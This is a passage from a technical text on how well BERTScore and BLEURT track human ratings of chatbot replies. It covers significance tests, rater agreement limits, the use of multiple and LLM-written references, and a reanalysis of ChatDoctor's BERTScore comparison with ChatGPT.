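These intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether BERTScore is better than BLEURT on this dataset. Both correlations come from the same 300 replies and the same ratings, so an odd batch of replies would tend to affect both. The Williams test takes this into account. It needs the two correlations with the ratings, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and the correlation $\rho_{12}$ between the two metrics' scores:

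$$t = (\rho_1 - \rho_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+\rho_{12})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,D + \left(\frac{\rho_1+\rho_2}{2}\right)^2(1-\rho_{12})^3}}$$

$$D = 1 - \rho_1^2 - \rho_2^2 - \rho_{12}^2 + 2\rho_1\rho_2\rho_{12}$$

With 300 replies, a value of $t$ above about 1.97 is significant at the 5% level. If BERTScore and BLEURT correlate at 0.6 with each other, $t$ is 1.65 and the difference could easily be due to chance. If they correlate at 0.8, $t$ is 2.34 and the difference is significant. The more strongly correlated two metrics are, the smaller the difference the test can detect.

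In the table, BERTScore correlates better with human ratings than BLEURT on four datasets and worse on two, and on EmpatheticDialogue neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence for preferring BERTScore. Only DSTC6 is large enough to make a small difference convincing, and there BERTScore's correlation is 0.043 higher.

### Ranking whole chatbots

For choosing between chatbots, the system-level correlation matters more. These are the Pearson values from the same study:

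| Dataset | Chatbots | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | 5 | 0.854 n.s. | 0.630 n.s. |
| PersonaChat | 4 | 0.241 n.s. | −0.125 n.s. |
| ConvAI2 | 4 | 0.918 n.s. | −0.777 n.s. |
| DailyDialog | 2 | −1.000 n.s. | 1.000 n.s. |
| EmpatheticDialogue | 2 | 1.000 n.s. | 1.000 n.s. |
| DSTC6 | 11 | 0.671 | 0.213 n.s. |

The values of plus and minus 1.000 again result from having only two chatbots. BERTScore's −1.000 means only that it gave the worse chatbot the higher average, which would happen half the time by chance. The study's Spearman columns don't mark these values as non-significant, so a hasty reader could mistake them for perfect results.

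The correlations with human ratings on the other small datasets are hardly more reliable. BERTScore's 0.854 on TopicalChat comes from only five chatbots, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.99. On ConvAI2, the correlation is 0.918 for BERTScore and −0.777 for BLEURT across the same four chatbots, so the two metrics must rank them quite differently.

Only the DSTC6 result for BERTScore is statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.91. The Spearman correlation for the same eleven chatbots is 0.265, which is not significant. When Pearson's correlation is that much higher than Spearman's, one or two chatbots with extreme averages often account for the difference. The 40,000 replies make each chatbot's average more precise, but there are still only eleven chatbots to rank.

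Yeh and colleagues find that metrics with a higher turn-level correlation tend to have a higher system-level correlation too, but they note an exception. On DSTC6, BERTScore had the best turn-level correlation, yet several other metrics had higher system-level correlations.

### When every reply is good

The correlation between a metric's scores and human ratings depends on both the metric and how much the replies differ in quality. Yeh and colleagues point out that weak chatbots make grammatical mistakes and go off topic, which makes their replies easy to tell apart from good ones. If all the replies come from strong chatbots, a metric has to rank fluent, relevant replies by how well they suit the context.

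The effect of a narrower range is easy to calculate. Suppose a metric's score is a straight-line function of quality plus random noise, and the noise stays the same while the spread of quality shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its earlier size. A correlation of $\rho$ then becomes

$$\rho' = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + u^2\rho^2}}$$

If the spread in reply quality halves, a correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.55 and one of 0.30 falls to 0.16, even though the metric is exactly as good as before. A correlation measured on replies of very mixed quality therefore probably overstates how well the metric would rank uniformly good ones, which is a problem for applying the 2021 results to current chatbots.

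Range doesn't fully explain the results in the 2021 study. The PersonaChat replies came from simple chatbots, yet BERTScore did worse on them (0.152) than on ConvAI2 (0.225), which has similar conversations but stronger chatbots.

When nearly all replies get the same rating, the ratings vary too little to measure a correlation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) gives no correlation for how understandable the replies were, because raters found almost all of them highly understandable. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) also had an undetermined correlation, and it reports accuracy for fluency but correlations for coherence and common sense.

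The difficulty affects people as well as metrics. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* describes pilot tests that asked people which of two replies was more reasonable. The raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently, so the study switched to a yes-or-no question.

### When raters disagree

If two people who read the same reply give it different ratings, no metric can match both. Suppose each rating is the reply's true quality plus the rater's own random error, and let $a$ be the correlation between two raters. A metric that measured true quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only $\sqrt{a}$ with one rater's ratings. Averaging over $k$ raters removes some of the error and raises the limit to

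$$\sqrt{\frac{ka}{1 + (k-1)a}}$$

Recent studies of dialogue report correlations of about 0.4 to 0.55 between human raters. In Zhang and Traum (2026), *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, two raters scored replies from two chatbots and a person in 20 conversations, and their ratings correlated at 0.44 on average. *MADial-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for chatbots that draw on memories of earlier conversations, reports correlations of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.41 in three settings and describes the first two as strong by the standards of psychology.

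With $a = 0.44$, the highest possible correlation is 0.66 with one rater's scores, 0.78 with the average of two raters and 0.89 with the average of five. A correlation of 0.30 with a single rater's scores would therefore correspond to about 0.45 with true quality. Rater disagreement explains part of why the metrics' correlations are so low, but most of the gap remains unexplained. The dialogue metrics in the last column of the first table were compared with the same ratings and often had correlations twice as high.

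In the 2016 study of Twitter and Ubuntu replies, ratings from one half of the raters had a correlation of 0.95 with ratings from the other half. This overstates how well individual raters agreed, because it compares averages over eleven or twelve people. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it implies a correlation of roughly 0.62 between two individual raters. The replies also included random utterances, which are easy to agree on.

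Raters may agree least on the best replies. Zhang and Traum's two raters correlated at 0.60 on replies from LAPDOG, a chatbot that looks up short stories to enrich its assigned personality, and at 0.49 on those from a simpler chatbot. On the human replies, which both raters liked best, the correlation was only 0.22. Each figure rests on 20 replies, so the confidence interval for the human replies runs from −0.24 to 0.60 and the pattern could be due to chance. A low correlation would be expected if the human replies were all fairly good, because the raters would then be judging small differences.

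The same study tested BLEU, ROUGE-L and single-word overlap. Their average correlations with the two raters' scores were between −0.01 and 0.19. Most of these were significantly lower than the correlations between the raters, according to Williams tests.

### Replies from current language models

The chatbots in the 2021 study are obsolete. The largest recent test of BERTScore on conversation uses UPHELD, the dataset that *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* introduced. Professional scriptwriters wrote conversations in which, for example, a chef guides a beginner through a recipe or an adviser helps a student choose a major. At each turn, language models including GPT-5, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek v3 also wrote replies. Five people then compared each model's reply with the scriptwriter's, without knowing which was which.

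The raters answered separate questions about content and quality, which makes the dataset especially useful here. One question was whether the two replies conveyed roughly the same information, from 1 to 5. Another was whether the model's reply was a reasonable way to continue the conversation, whatever the scriptwriter had written. The researchers repeated the exercise with conversations from two older collections, LLM Arena and Topical-Chat. In this table, the first number in each cell is the correlation with content match and the second is the correlation with reasonableness:

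| Metric | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.40 / 0.14 | 0.45 / 0.19 | 0.42 / 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 0.34 / 0.12 | 0.49 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.06 |
| Cosine similarity of one vector per reply | 0.58 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.01 |

BERTScore measures similarity to the reference moderately well and reasonableness very poorly. On UPHELD, the single-vector similarity tracked content match best of the three measures but had almost no relation to reasonableness. A metric that measures similarity better therefore doesn't necessarily measure quality better, at least when most replies are acceptable.

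The small number of "unreasonable" ratings limits how high the correlations with reasonableness can be. Every model except a baseline of random replies scored well above 80% of the maximum, so most ratings were "reasonable". If nine in ten were, and the metric's scores followed a bell curve, even a metric that scored every reasonable reply above every unreasonable one would have a correlation of only about 0.59. This makes the correlation of 0.14 slightly less bad, but it is still far below 0.59.

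UPHELD also tested its claim that a single reference is enough for conversations about tasks. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each of 100 turns and judged whether the two had similar content. The replies were similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But two replies from one model are likely to be more alike than replies from two people, so the test probably understates how much good replies can vary.

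On UPHELD, BERTScore's precision had a correlation of 0.17 with human ratings of reasonableness, and its recall had a correlation of 0.07. The instructions allowed raters to call a reply unreasonable for being too wordy, and extra material lowers precision but not recall. With less strict instructions, recall might have the higher correlation.

Agreement among the UPHELD raters was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.33, and all five raters gave the same score about a quarter of the time. BERTScore F1's correlation with content match rose from 0.33 on all replies in this analysis to 0.65 on those where the raters agreed completely. The rise can't be credited entirely to cleaner ratings, because the raters agreed most on the random replies and on a baseline in which GPT-4o rephrased the scriptwriter's own words, which are also the easiest replies for a metric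 to score.

Other recent studies fit this picture, although none of them tests BLEURT:

- *DRE* (2025) compared metrics on three datasets of open conversation. Word-overlap metrics had correlations below 0.4 with human ratings, and embedding-based metrics had 0.1 to 0.4. Most metrics that use a large language model were above 0.6.
- *CUS-QA* (2025) tested open-ended questions that need local knowledge, which are not conversations but have fairly definite answers. At the system level, BLEU and ROUGE-L had correlations above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness on text questions, and BERTScore did worse than they did. On questions about images, BERTScore's correlation was sometimes negative. All the metrics were less reliable on single answers.
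- Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric*, had 75 students rate ChatGPT's answers to questions about their university. ROUGE and BLEU agreed better with the ratings of clarity than with those of accuracy. That is discouraging, since accuracy is what a reference should help most with, but the pilot used only three questions for each criterion.

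### The 2026 DiffScore results

Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFSCORE*, compared BERTScore with newer metrics on sentences written for dialogue systems. Their own metric, DiffScore, hides parts of a text and measures how easily a language model can restore them. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and G-Eval prompts GPT-4 to grade it. The three datasets, BAGEL, SFRES and SFHOT, contain sentences that programs generated from structured data, much like the restaurant and video game sentences in the previous section. People rated how informative, natural and good overall each sentence was. These are the correlations, averaged over the three ratings:

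| Metric | BAGEL | SFRES | SFHOT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| BERTScore | 0.290 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.207 |
| BARTScore | 0.267 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.240 |
| G-Eval | 0.195 | 0.268 | 0.271 | 0.245 |
| DiffScore, fine-tuned | 0.323 | 0.311 | 0.297 | 0.310 |

BERTScore follows human ratings of dialogue far better than BLEU does and somewhat less well than the newer metrics, though it beats BARTScore and G-Eval on BAGEL. On the translations in the same paper, it was level with BARTScore and ahead of G-Eval.

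Lai and colleagues label these figures as system-level Spearman correlations, but they look like correlations over single sentences. With five systems and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be a multiple of 0.1, and the paper has values such as 0.003 and 0.334. Those would need dozens of systems, though they could easily come from the datasets' 404, 1,181 and 875 sentences.

If the figures are indeed for single sentences, they are comparable to the turn-level results of Yeh and colleagues, where BERTScore's average Spearman correlation over the six datasets was 0.190, almost the same as its 0.207 here. The structured data determines the content of these sentences, so the one-to-many problem should be much milder than in open conversation. BERTScore still correlated only weakly with the ratings, perhaps because most of the sentences were about equally good.

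## Using more than one reference

The correlations in dialogue are so low partly because a conversation allows many good replies and most test sets contain only one. The most direct remedy is to collect more references and leave the metrics as they are.

### The highest score or the mean

With $K$ references $g_1, \dots, g_K$ for a context, and a metric $d$ that compares two texts, the candidate $r$ usually gets the score

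$$s(r) = \max_{k} d(r, g_k)$$

The alternative is to average the $K$ scores. Suppose the dinner question gets a second reference, "You could make a mushroom risotto at home." These BERTScore F1 values are invented, and the last candidate is a new one:

| Candidate | Indian place reference | Risotto reference | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.885 |
| Risotto reply | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.875 |
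| Steak reply | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.885 |
| "I'm not sure, sorry." | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.860 |

With only the first reference, the risotto reply scores below "I'm not sure, sorry." If we score each reply against both references and keep the higher score, the risotto reply is 0.06 ahead. If we average the two scores instead, it is only 0.015 ahead, because a good reply resembles one reference and differs from the others, while a bland reply is moderately similar to all of them. Taking the highest score therefore seems better in principle.

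The steak reply still scores highest. Extra references raise the scores of good replies that differ from the first reference, but they don't lower the scores of bad replies that resemble it.

### A hundred contexts with five replies each

The first large test in dialogue was *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, by Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019). They paid crowdworkers to write four more replies to each of 6,740 contexts from 1,000 everyday conversations in the DailyDialog test set. In a check of 100 contexts, raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the original ones.

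They then chose 100 contexts at random and collected five replies to each, four from chatbots and one from a person. Five crowdworkers rated how appropriate each reply was. These are the turn-level Pearson correlations with the ratings:

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.180 | 0.291 |
| METEOR | 0.187 | 0.286 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.141 | 0.280 |
| Greedy matching | 0.115 | 0.235 |
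| Embedding average | −0.007 | 0.064 |

The study didn't include BERTScore. The correlation for greedy matching, BERTScore's close relative, doubled but was still only 0.235.

One exchange shows where the gain comes from. A customer asks for the check, and the chatbot answers, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." Raters gave this reply 5 out of 5. The original reference was "ok, how was everything?", and the reply's METEOR score against it was 0.05. The score rose to 0.34 with the new references, which included "i'll be right back with it".

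Extra references also changed how human replies compared with those of the chatbots. With one reference, BLEU-2 scored human replies lower than those of three of the four chatbots, but with several it scored them highest by a wide margin. Gupta and colleagues conclude that human replies consistently score higher than chatbot replies when there are multiple references, but their own results for greedy matching contradict this. Even with the extra references, greedy matching gave one neural chatbot 0.765 and people 0.756. This is a warning for BERTScore users that adding references doesn't remove a metric's bias toward safe, typical wording.

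Gupta and colleagues point out that extra references raise the scores of dull replies too. They also suggest collecting more references for open questions, such as "What did you do yesterday?", than for narrow ones, such as "Would you like to dance?" This seems a sensible way to spend a fixed budget.

### Good replies and deliberately misleading ones

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces DailyDialog++, a dataset drawn from the same source of conversations. It has 19,071 contexts, each with five relevant replies written by people. For 11,429 of the contexts, people also wrote five adversarial replies, which borrow words or themes from the conversation but don't fit it. For example, when a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, a relevant reply is "Start your timer, here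 we go," and an adversarial one is "Push up the window and look out for a minute."

The first test measured how well metrics could distinguish relevant replies from replies drawn at random from other conversations. Each relevant reply served in turn as the candidate, with the other four available as references. The researchers used separate data to choose each untrained metric's cut-off between "relevant" and "irrelevant". Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

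| Metric | Correlation, one reference | Correlation, four references | Accuracy, one reference | Accuracy, four references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 61.3% | 68.8% |
| Greedy matching | 0.24 | 0.32 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.39 | 63.7% | 68.6% |

The four-reference columns use the highest score across the references. For BERTScore, the mean gave the same correlation and an accuracy of 69.1%, so the choice made almost no difference here. With four references, BERTScore no longer beat BLEU-1. When there are enough references, some probably share words with a good reply, which is enough for BLEU to give it a high score.

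An accuracy of 69% is poor for a test whose bad replies come from unrelated conversations. DEB, the same researchers' reference-free metric, reached 88.3%.

The researchers didn't run BERTScore on the second test set, the adversarial replies, which they had designed to fool metrics that take the context as input. The closest evidence for BERTScore and BLEURT comes from the BERT regressor, a BERT model trained, much like BLEURT, to judge a candidate against a reference. Its accuracy fell from 73.4% with random replies to 67.6% with adversarial ones, while DEB fell from 88.3% to 66.8%. After further training that included adversarial replies, the regressor recovered to 74.6% and DEB to 92.7%.

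Words borrowed from the context should mislead BERTScore only when the references contain them too, which happens often in conversation, as with the steak reply. *SLIDE* (2024) provides some indirect evidence. Three people rated 600 pairs of contexts and replies from DailyDialog++, and BERTScore correlated with their ratings at 0.419, the highest of the metrics that don't use a large language model or a model trained for dialogue. The best plain GPT-4 prompt reached 0.723. The rated replies apparently include adversarial ones, so BERTScore doesn't fail completely on them, but a judge that sees the context does much better.

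### How many references are worth collecting

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *REAM#*, had far more references to work with. They collected 5,000 posts from Chinese social media, with up to 200 real replies to each, and generated 14 chatbot replies per post. Five people rated every chatbot reply from 1 to 5. For each of 500 test posts, the researchers computed the Pearson correlation between a metric's scores and the ratings over the 14 replies, then averaged the correlations. BLEU here means the highest single-reference BLEU:

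| References | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.379 |
| 10 | 0.404 | 0.402 |
| 20 | 0.408 | 0.409 |
| 30 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 40 | 0.431 | 0.425 |

BERTScore's correlation with human ratings rises from 0.355 with 3 references to 0.404 with 10, a gain of 0.007 per added reference. With 40 references it reaches 0.431, a gain of less than 0.001 per added reference. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, BERTScore puts about 62% of pairs of replies in the same order as the raters with 3 references, and about 64% with 40. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern on DailyDialog, where correlations rose sharply over the first three to five references and levelled off at around eight.

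The time needed to write references grows in proportion to their number. If one takes a minute, ten references for each of 1,000 contexts take 167 hours, and forty take 667. If a rating takes 20 seconds, three people can each rate the replies of five chatbots to all 1,000 contexts in a total of 83 hours, and the result is far more trustworthy. Writing references is therefore worth the time only when you will use the same test set for many comparisons, for example during months of small changes to one chatbot.

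The quality of the references also matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced five of ten good references with replies to other posts, the correlations of both metrics fell. Bland references are harmful too, because under the highest-score rule a single "I don't know" among the references gives every "I don't know" from a chatbot a near-perfect score.

*REAM#* also includes a model that helps choose which references to add by predicting how reliable a set of them will be. Using it to add nine references to an initial one raised BERTScore's correlation from 0.288 to 0.389. But ten references drawn at random reached 0.404 in the table above, apparently on the same test posts, so the benefit of choosing them this way is doubtful.

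All three of these dialogue studies used chatbots that are now obsolete, and none tested BLEURT. Extra references may help less with today's replies. *References Matter* (2025) tested this on summaries. For summaries from older systems, adding references steadily improved the metrics' correlations with human ratings. For summaries from large language models, it had no effect or made the correlations slightly worse. BLEURT with one reference typically did worse than ROUGE. It would not be surprising if extra references also failed to help with chatbot replies, because even ten references can't help much if nearly every reply is acceptable.

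### A reference as a rated benchmark

A reference can also serve as an example of known quality that the chatbot's reply need not resemble. *RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) bases both its ratings and its metric on this idea. Annotators read the context, the reference and its score, and a chatbot's reply. They rated the reply above the reference's score if it was better than the reference, below if it was worse, and the same if there was no real difference. This produced ratings for 10,112 dialogues in three datasets.

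The metric takes the context, the reference and the candidate as one sequence and predicts a score for each of the two replies. With $s_r$ and $s_g$ for the human scores of the candidate and the reference, and hats for predictions, training lowers

$$\ell = (\hat{s}_r - s_r)^2 + (\hat{s}_g - s_g)^2 + \ell_{\text{rank}} + \ell_{\text{gen}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{rank}}$ penalizes the model for scoring the reference higher than the candidate when people preferred the candidate. The term $\ell_{\text{gen}}$ trains the model to write the reference from the context, which should teach it something about which replies fit.

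For the risotto reply, the model has to predict whether the suggestion is as good as the Indian restaurant, so a different meaning is no longer an error in itself. It can also learn to mark down the steak reply, since the sister's diet is part of its input. These are the Pearson correlations on the three datasets:

| Metric | Twitter chat | Emotional conversations | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
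| BERTScore | 0.296 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| BLEURT | 0.353 | 0.343 | 0.105 |
| GRADE (reference-free) | 0.491 | 0.549 | −0.031 |
| RADE, general training only | 0.472 | 0.650 | 0.386 |
| RADE, with training on each dataset | 0.601 | 0.863 | 0.470 |

The last row gives RADE an advantage, because its extra training used ratings from the same annotators and replies from the same chatbots as the test. The row above it is a fairer comparison, and RADE still beats BERTScore and BLEURT there on every dataset. RADE also beats them on the TopicalChat and PersonaChat ratings that Yeh and colleagues used, with correlations of 0.480 and 0.451.

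Some of the gain comes from training on dialogue ratings. A plain BERT model trained on the same ratings reached 0.304, 0.501 and 0.331 on the three datasets, better than BLEURT on two of them. RADE needed only 800 rated examples per dataset to beat all the other metrics, and a small team could collect that many.

### True and false references

The steak reply scores well because the references describe only good answers. One can add bad answers and subtract the similarity to them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, did this for 817 questions that tempt people, and language models trained on their writing, to repeat a popular mistake. Each question has several true and several false reference answers. With $T$ for the true ones and $F$ for the false ones, the score is

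$$s(r) = \max_{g \in T} \text{BLEURT}(r, g) - \max_{g \in F} \text{BLEURT}(r, g)$$

An answer with a positive score counts as true. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. A true reference is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot." If a false reference mentions arthritis, GPT-3's answer is closer to the false reference and counts as false.

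The researchers compared these labels with their own judgments of the answers. The table gives the share of questions on which a method agreed with them. "Always false" labels every answer false, and GPT-judge is a GPT-3 model that they trained on about 22,000 labelled answers:

| Answers from | Always false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.908 | 0.962 |
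| GPT-3, smallest | 0.632 | 0.657 | 0.643 | 0.902 |
| GPT-3, largest, with a prompt that encourages falsehoods | 0.875 | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.936 |
| A person | 0.06 | 0.717 | 0.721 | 0.895 |

BLEURT's 0.908 looks best, but always answering "false" gives 0.796. Averaged over all 19 combinations of model and prompt in the study, BLEURT agreed with the human labels 74% of the time, compared with 72% for ROUGE-1, 62% for always answering "false" and 90% for GPT-judge. BLEURT did badly on the person's answers, 94% of which were true. It may have mistaken corrections for the errors they correct, since "No, cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis" is very close to the false reference.

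The method works well for questions whose likely mistakes are known in advance, such as those about a shop's return policy, but poorly for open conversation, where nobody can list the bad replies.

BLEURT is still used in this role, but mostly as a second check. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) labels TruthfulQA answers with a large language model, Qwen3-32B, and repeats the analysis with a small BLEURT checkpoint to show that the results hold. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) keeps the small encoder but trains it on questions, candidates and references together. After training on English alone, the encoder was 96% to 98% accurate on exam questions in 12 languages, about the same as two language models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. A rule that searches the text for the answer was 86% to 90% accurate. Including the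 question and training for the task evidently matter more than the size of the model, at least where answers are definite.

### References written by language models

If references are expensive to write, a language model can produce them. The idea predates ChatGPT. In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added automatic paraphrases to translation references. This generally improved BLEU slightly, and human paraphrases written to be as varied as possible did little better. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) got larger gains by asking linguists to reword the existing references, which improved every modern metric they tried, including ones that compare embeddings.

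Large language models can write such paraphrases at almost no cost. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) added references from GPT-3.5 and raised BLEURT-20's agreement with human rankings of translations by about 1.7 percentage points. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) found improvements in evaluating translation and summarization, and *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (2023) found that metrics including BERTScore and BLEURT improved at evaluating generated questions.

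A paraphrase of "Try the Indian place" won't help the risotto reply, though, so in dialogue the model has to write replies that say different things. For *SLIDE*, GPT-4 wrote five good replies and five adversarial ones to each of thousands of contexts, and people judged more than 98% of a sample of 1,200 appropriate. A language model can therefore write acceptable references for chat, but these studies haven't tested whether they improve BERTScore or BLEURT as much as human ones do.

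The closest test used RADE on rated conversations that came without references. RADE's correlation with the ratings was 0.343 when the reference was a reply from GPT-3, and 0.381 when it was a real reply retrieved from a collection of other conversations. The best rival metric's correlation was 0.319.

The newest work gives machine-written references to LLM judges. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) supplied 11 open-weight judges with answers from GPT-4o, two Claude models, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. References from all five models helped. The researchers also combined verdicts based on different references by voting.

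The source of the references can bias a comparison made with BERTScore or BLEURT. If GPT-4 writes them all, a chatbot built on GPT-4 will probably score higher because it shares GPT-4's wording, whether or not people prefer its replies. Using references from several unrelated models, none of them under test, reduces this bias. It is also worth collecting human references for about a hundred contexts to check that the chatbots rank in the same order.

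## Comparing two chatbots whose scores are close

Two chatbots often get nearly equal average scores on the same test set, such as 0.912 and 0.902. The difference may be sampling noise that would disappear with another set of conversations, or it may depend on the encoder or checkpoint used. Even a reliable difference may not reflect anything people would notice in the replies. Standard statistical methods account for sampling noise, but the other two problems need evidence that published comparisons often lack.

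### How much of a margin is noise

Both chatbots reply to the same contexts, so one can subtract their scores context by context. If $d_j$ is chatbot A's score minus chatbot B's score on context $j$, the margin is the average difference $\bar{d}$. With $n$ contexts and a standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences, the paired 95% interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose there are 200 contexts, the average difference is 0.010 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.06. The standard error is then 0.0042, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.018. A's lead is probably real, but it could be as small as a fifth of the measured average or nearly twice as large.

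Subtracting the two scores for each context first helps because some contexts are harder than others for both chatbots. If each chatbot's scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.06. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard deviation of 0.085 and an interval from −0.002 to 0.022, which includes zero.

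The paired bootstrap finds the interval by simulation. A program draws 200 contexts at random, with replacement, from the 200 in the test set, so some contexts come up more than once and others not at all. It averages the differences for the drawn contexts and repeats the procedure, say, 10,000 times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these averages. For BERTScore and BLEURT, which are averages over replies, this interval will be close to the formula's. The bootstrap is more useful for figures that aren't simple averages, such as BLEU for a whole test set. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) uses the bootstrap for BLEU and a paired t-test for metrics that average over sentences.

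Many test sets contain several turns from each conversation, and the score differences within one conversation tend to be alike. With $m$ turns per conversation whose differences correlate at $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}$. If the 200 replies come from 40 conversations of five turns each and $r$ is 0.2, the factor is 1.34 and the interval widens to between −0.001 and 0.021, so A's lead is no longer significant. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation if it resamples whole conversations instead of single turns.

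### How many replies it takes

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. To detect a true margin $\delta$ at the 5% level with the usual 80% power, one needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

replies. With a standard deviation of 0.06, a margin of 0.010 needs 282 replies and a margin of 0.004 needs about 1,760.

Smaller test sets also make significant results misleading. With 200 replies, a true margin of 0.004 reaches significance only about 16% of the time, because the observed margin has to be at least 0.0083, more than twice the true one. A team that reports only its significant results will therefore overstate its improvements.

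Comparing many versions of a chatbot adds another source of error. Ten versions make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly by chance. It is safer to pick the best version on one set of conversations and then compare it with the current chatbot on a fresh set.

### ChatDoctor against ChatGPT

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built the medical chatbot ChatDoctor by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B language model on about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors from one medical website. They took roughly 10,000 questions from another site, iCliniq, and used the doctors' answers there as references. ChatDoctor's average BERTScore F1 was 0.8446 and ChatGPT's was 0.8406.

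They printed these averages as 0.8446 ± 0.0138 and 0.8406 ± 0.0143 without defining the values after the ± sign. If those were margins of error for the averages, a gap of 0.004 would look like noise. But the paired t-test gave a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-111}$. With 10,000 questions, that means the gap is about 23 times its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.00018 and the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.018. These figures are consistent with the ± values being standard deviations across single replies and the two chatbots' scores having a correlation of about 0.2.

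The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 0.0037 to 0.0043, so noise doesn't explain it. But the gap is very small. If the differences follow a bell curve, ChatDoctor's reply scored higher in about 59% of the conversations and ChatGPT's in 41%. With 10,000 questions, the test has 80% power to detect a gap of 0.0005, and even the difference in recall, 0.8451 against 0.8445, was significant, so a significant p-value here shows only that the two averages aren't identical.

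*Clinical Insights* (2024), a review of language models in medicine, nevertheless drew the broad conclusion from ChatDoctor's higher F1 that smaller specialised models can be effective alternatives to large commercial ones. It also warned that BERTScore may miss critical factual errors.

In 2025, two researchers scored the chatbots again with a different encoder. Li and colleagues had not named theirs, and Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, concluded from their own experiments that it was probably RoBERTa. In an appendix they set those scores beside new ones from BERT and added their own medical chatbot, ChatBioGPT:

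| Encoder and score | ChatGPT | ChatDoctor | ChatBioGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, precision | 0.8370 | 0.8444 | 0.8345 |
| RoBERTa, recall | 0.8445 | 0.8451 | 0.8418 |
| RoBERTa, F1 | 0.8406 | 0.8446 | 0.8380 |
| BERT, precision | 0.5272 | 0.5311 | 0.5565 |
| BERT, recall | 0.5704 | 0.5390 | 0.5788 |
| BERT, F1 | 0.5454 | 0.5335 | 0.5662 |

The F1 order of the three chatbots reverses between encoders, with ChatDoctor first with RoBERTa and last with BERT. ChatDoctor has higher precision than ChatGPT with both encoders, so the change in their order comes from recall. With BERT, ChatGPT's recall is 0.031 higher, which outweighs its lower precision. If Zhu and Tran generated new replies from the two older chatbots, part of the reversal could come from the replies rather than the encoder.

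The new ± values, 0.0013 for ChatGPT's F1 and 0.0010 for ChatDoctor's, are about ten times smaller than the old ones. Zhu and Tran don't define theirs either, but values of this size would fit the uncertainty of an average over 10,000 replies. Their RoBERTa results list the original ±0.0138 for ChatDoctor next to ±0.0003 for ChatBioGPT. These two numbers probably measure different things, but a reader could easily conclude from them that ChatBioGPT is far more consistent.

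With BERT, ChatGPT leads ChatDoctor by 0.0119, about seven standard errors even if we treat the ± values as standard errors and ignore the pairing. Both encoders give a margin that is clearly more than noise, but they rank the two chatbots in opposite order. A significance test on one encoder's scores could not have revealed this disagreement.

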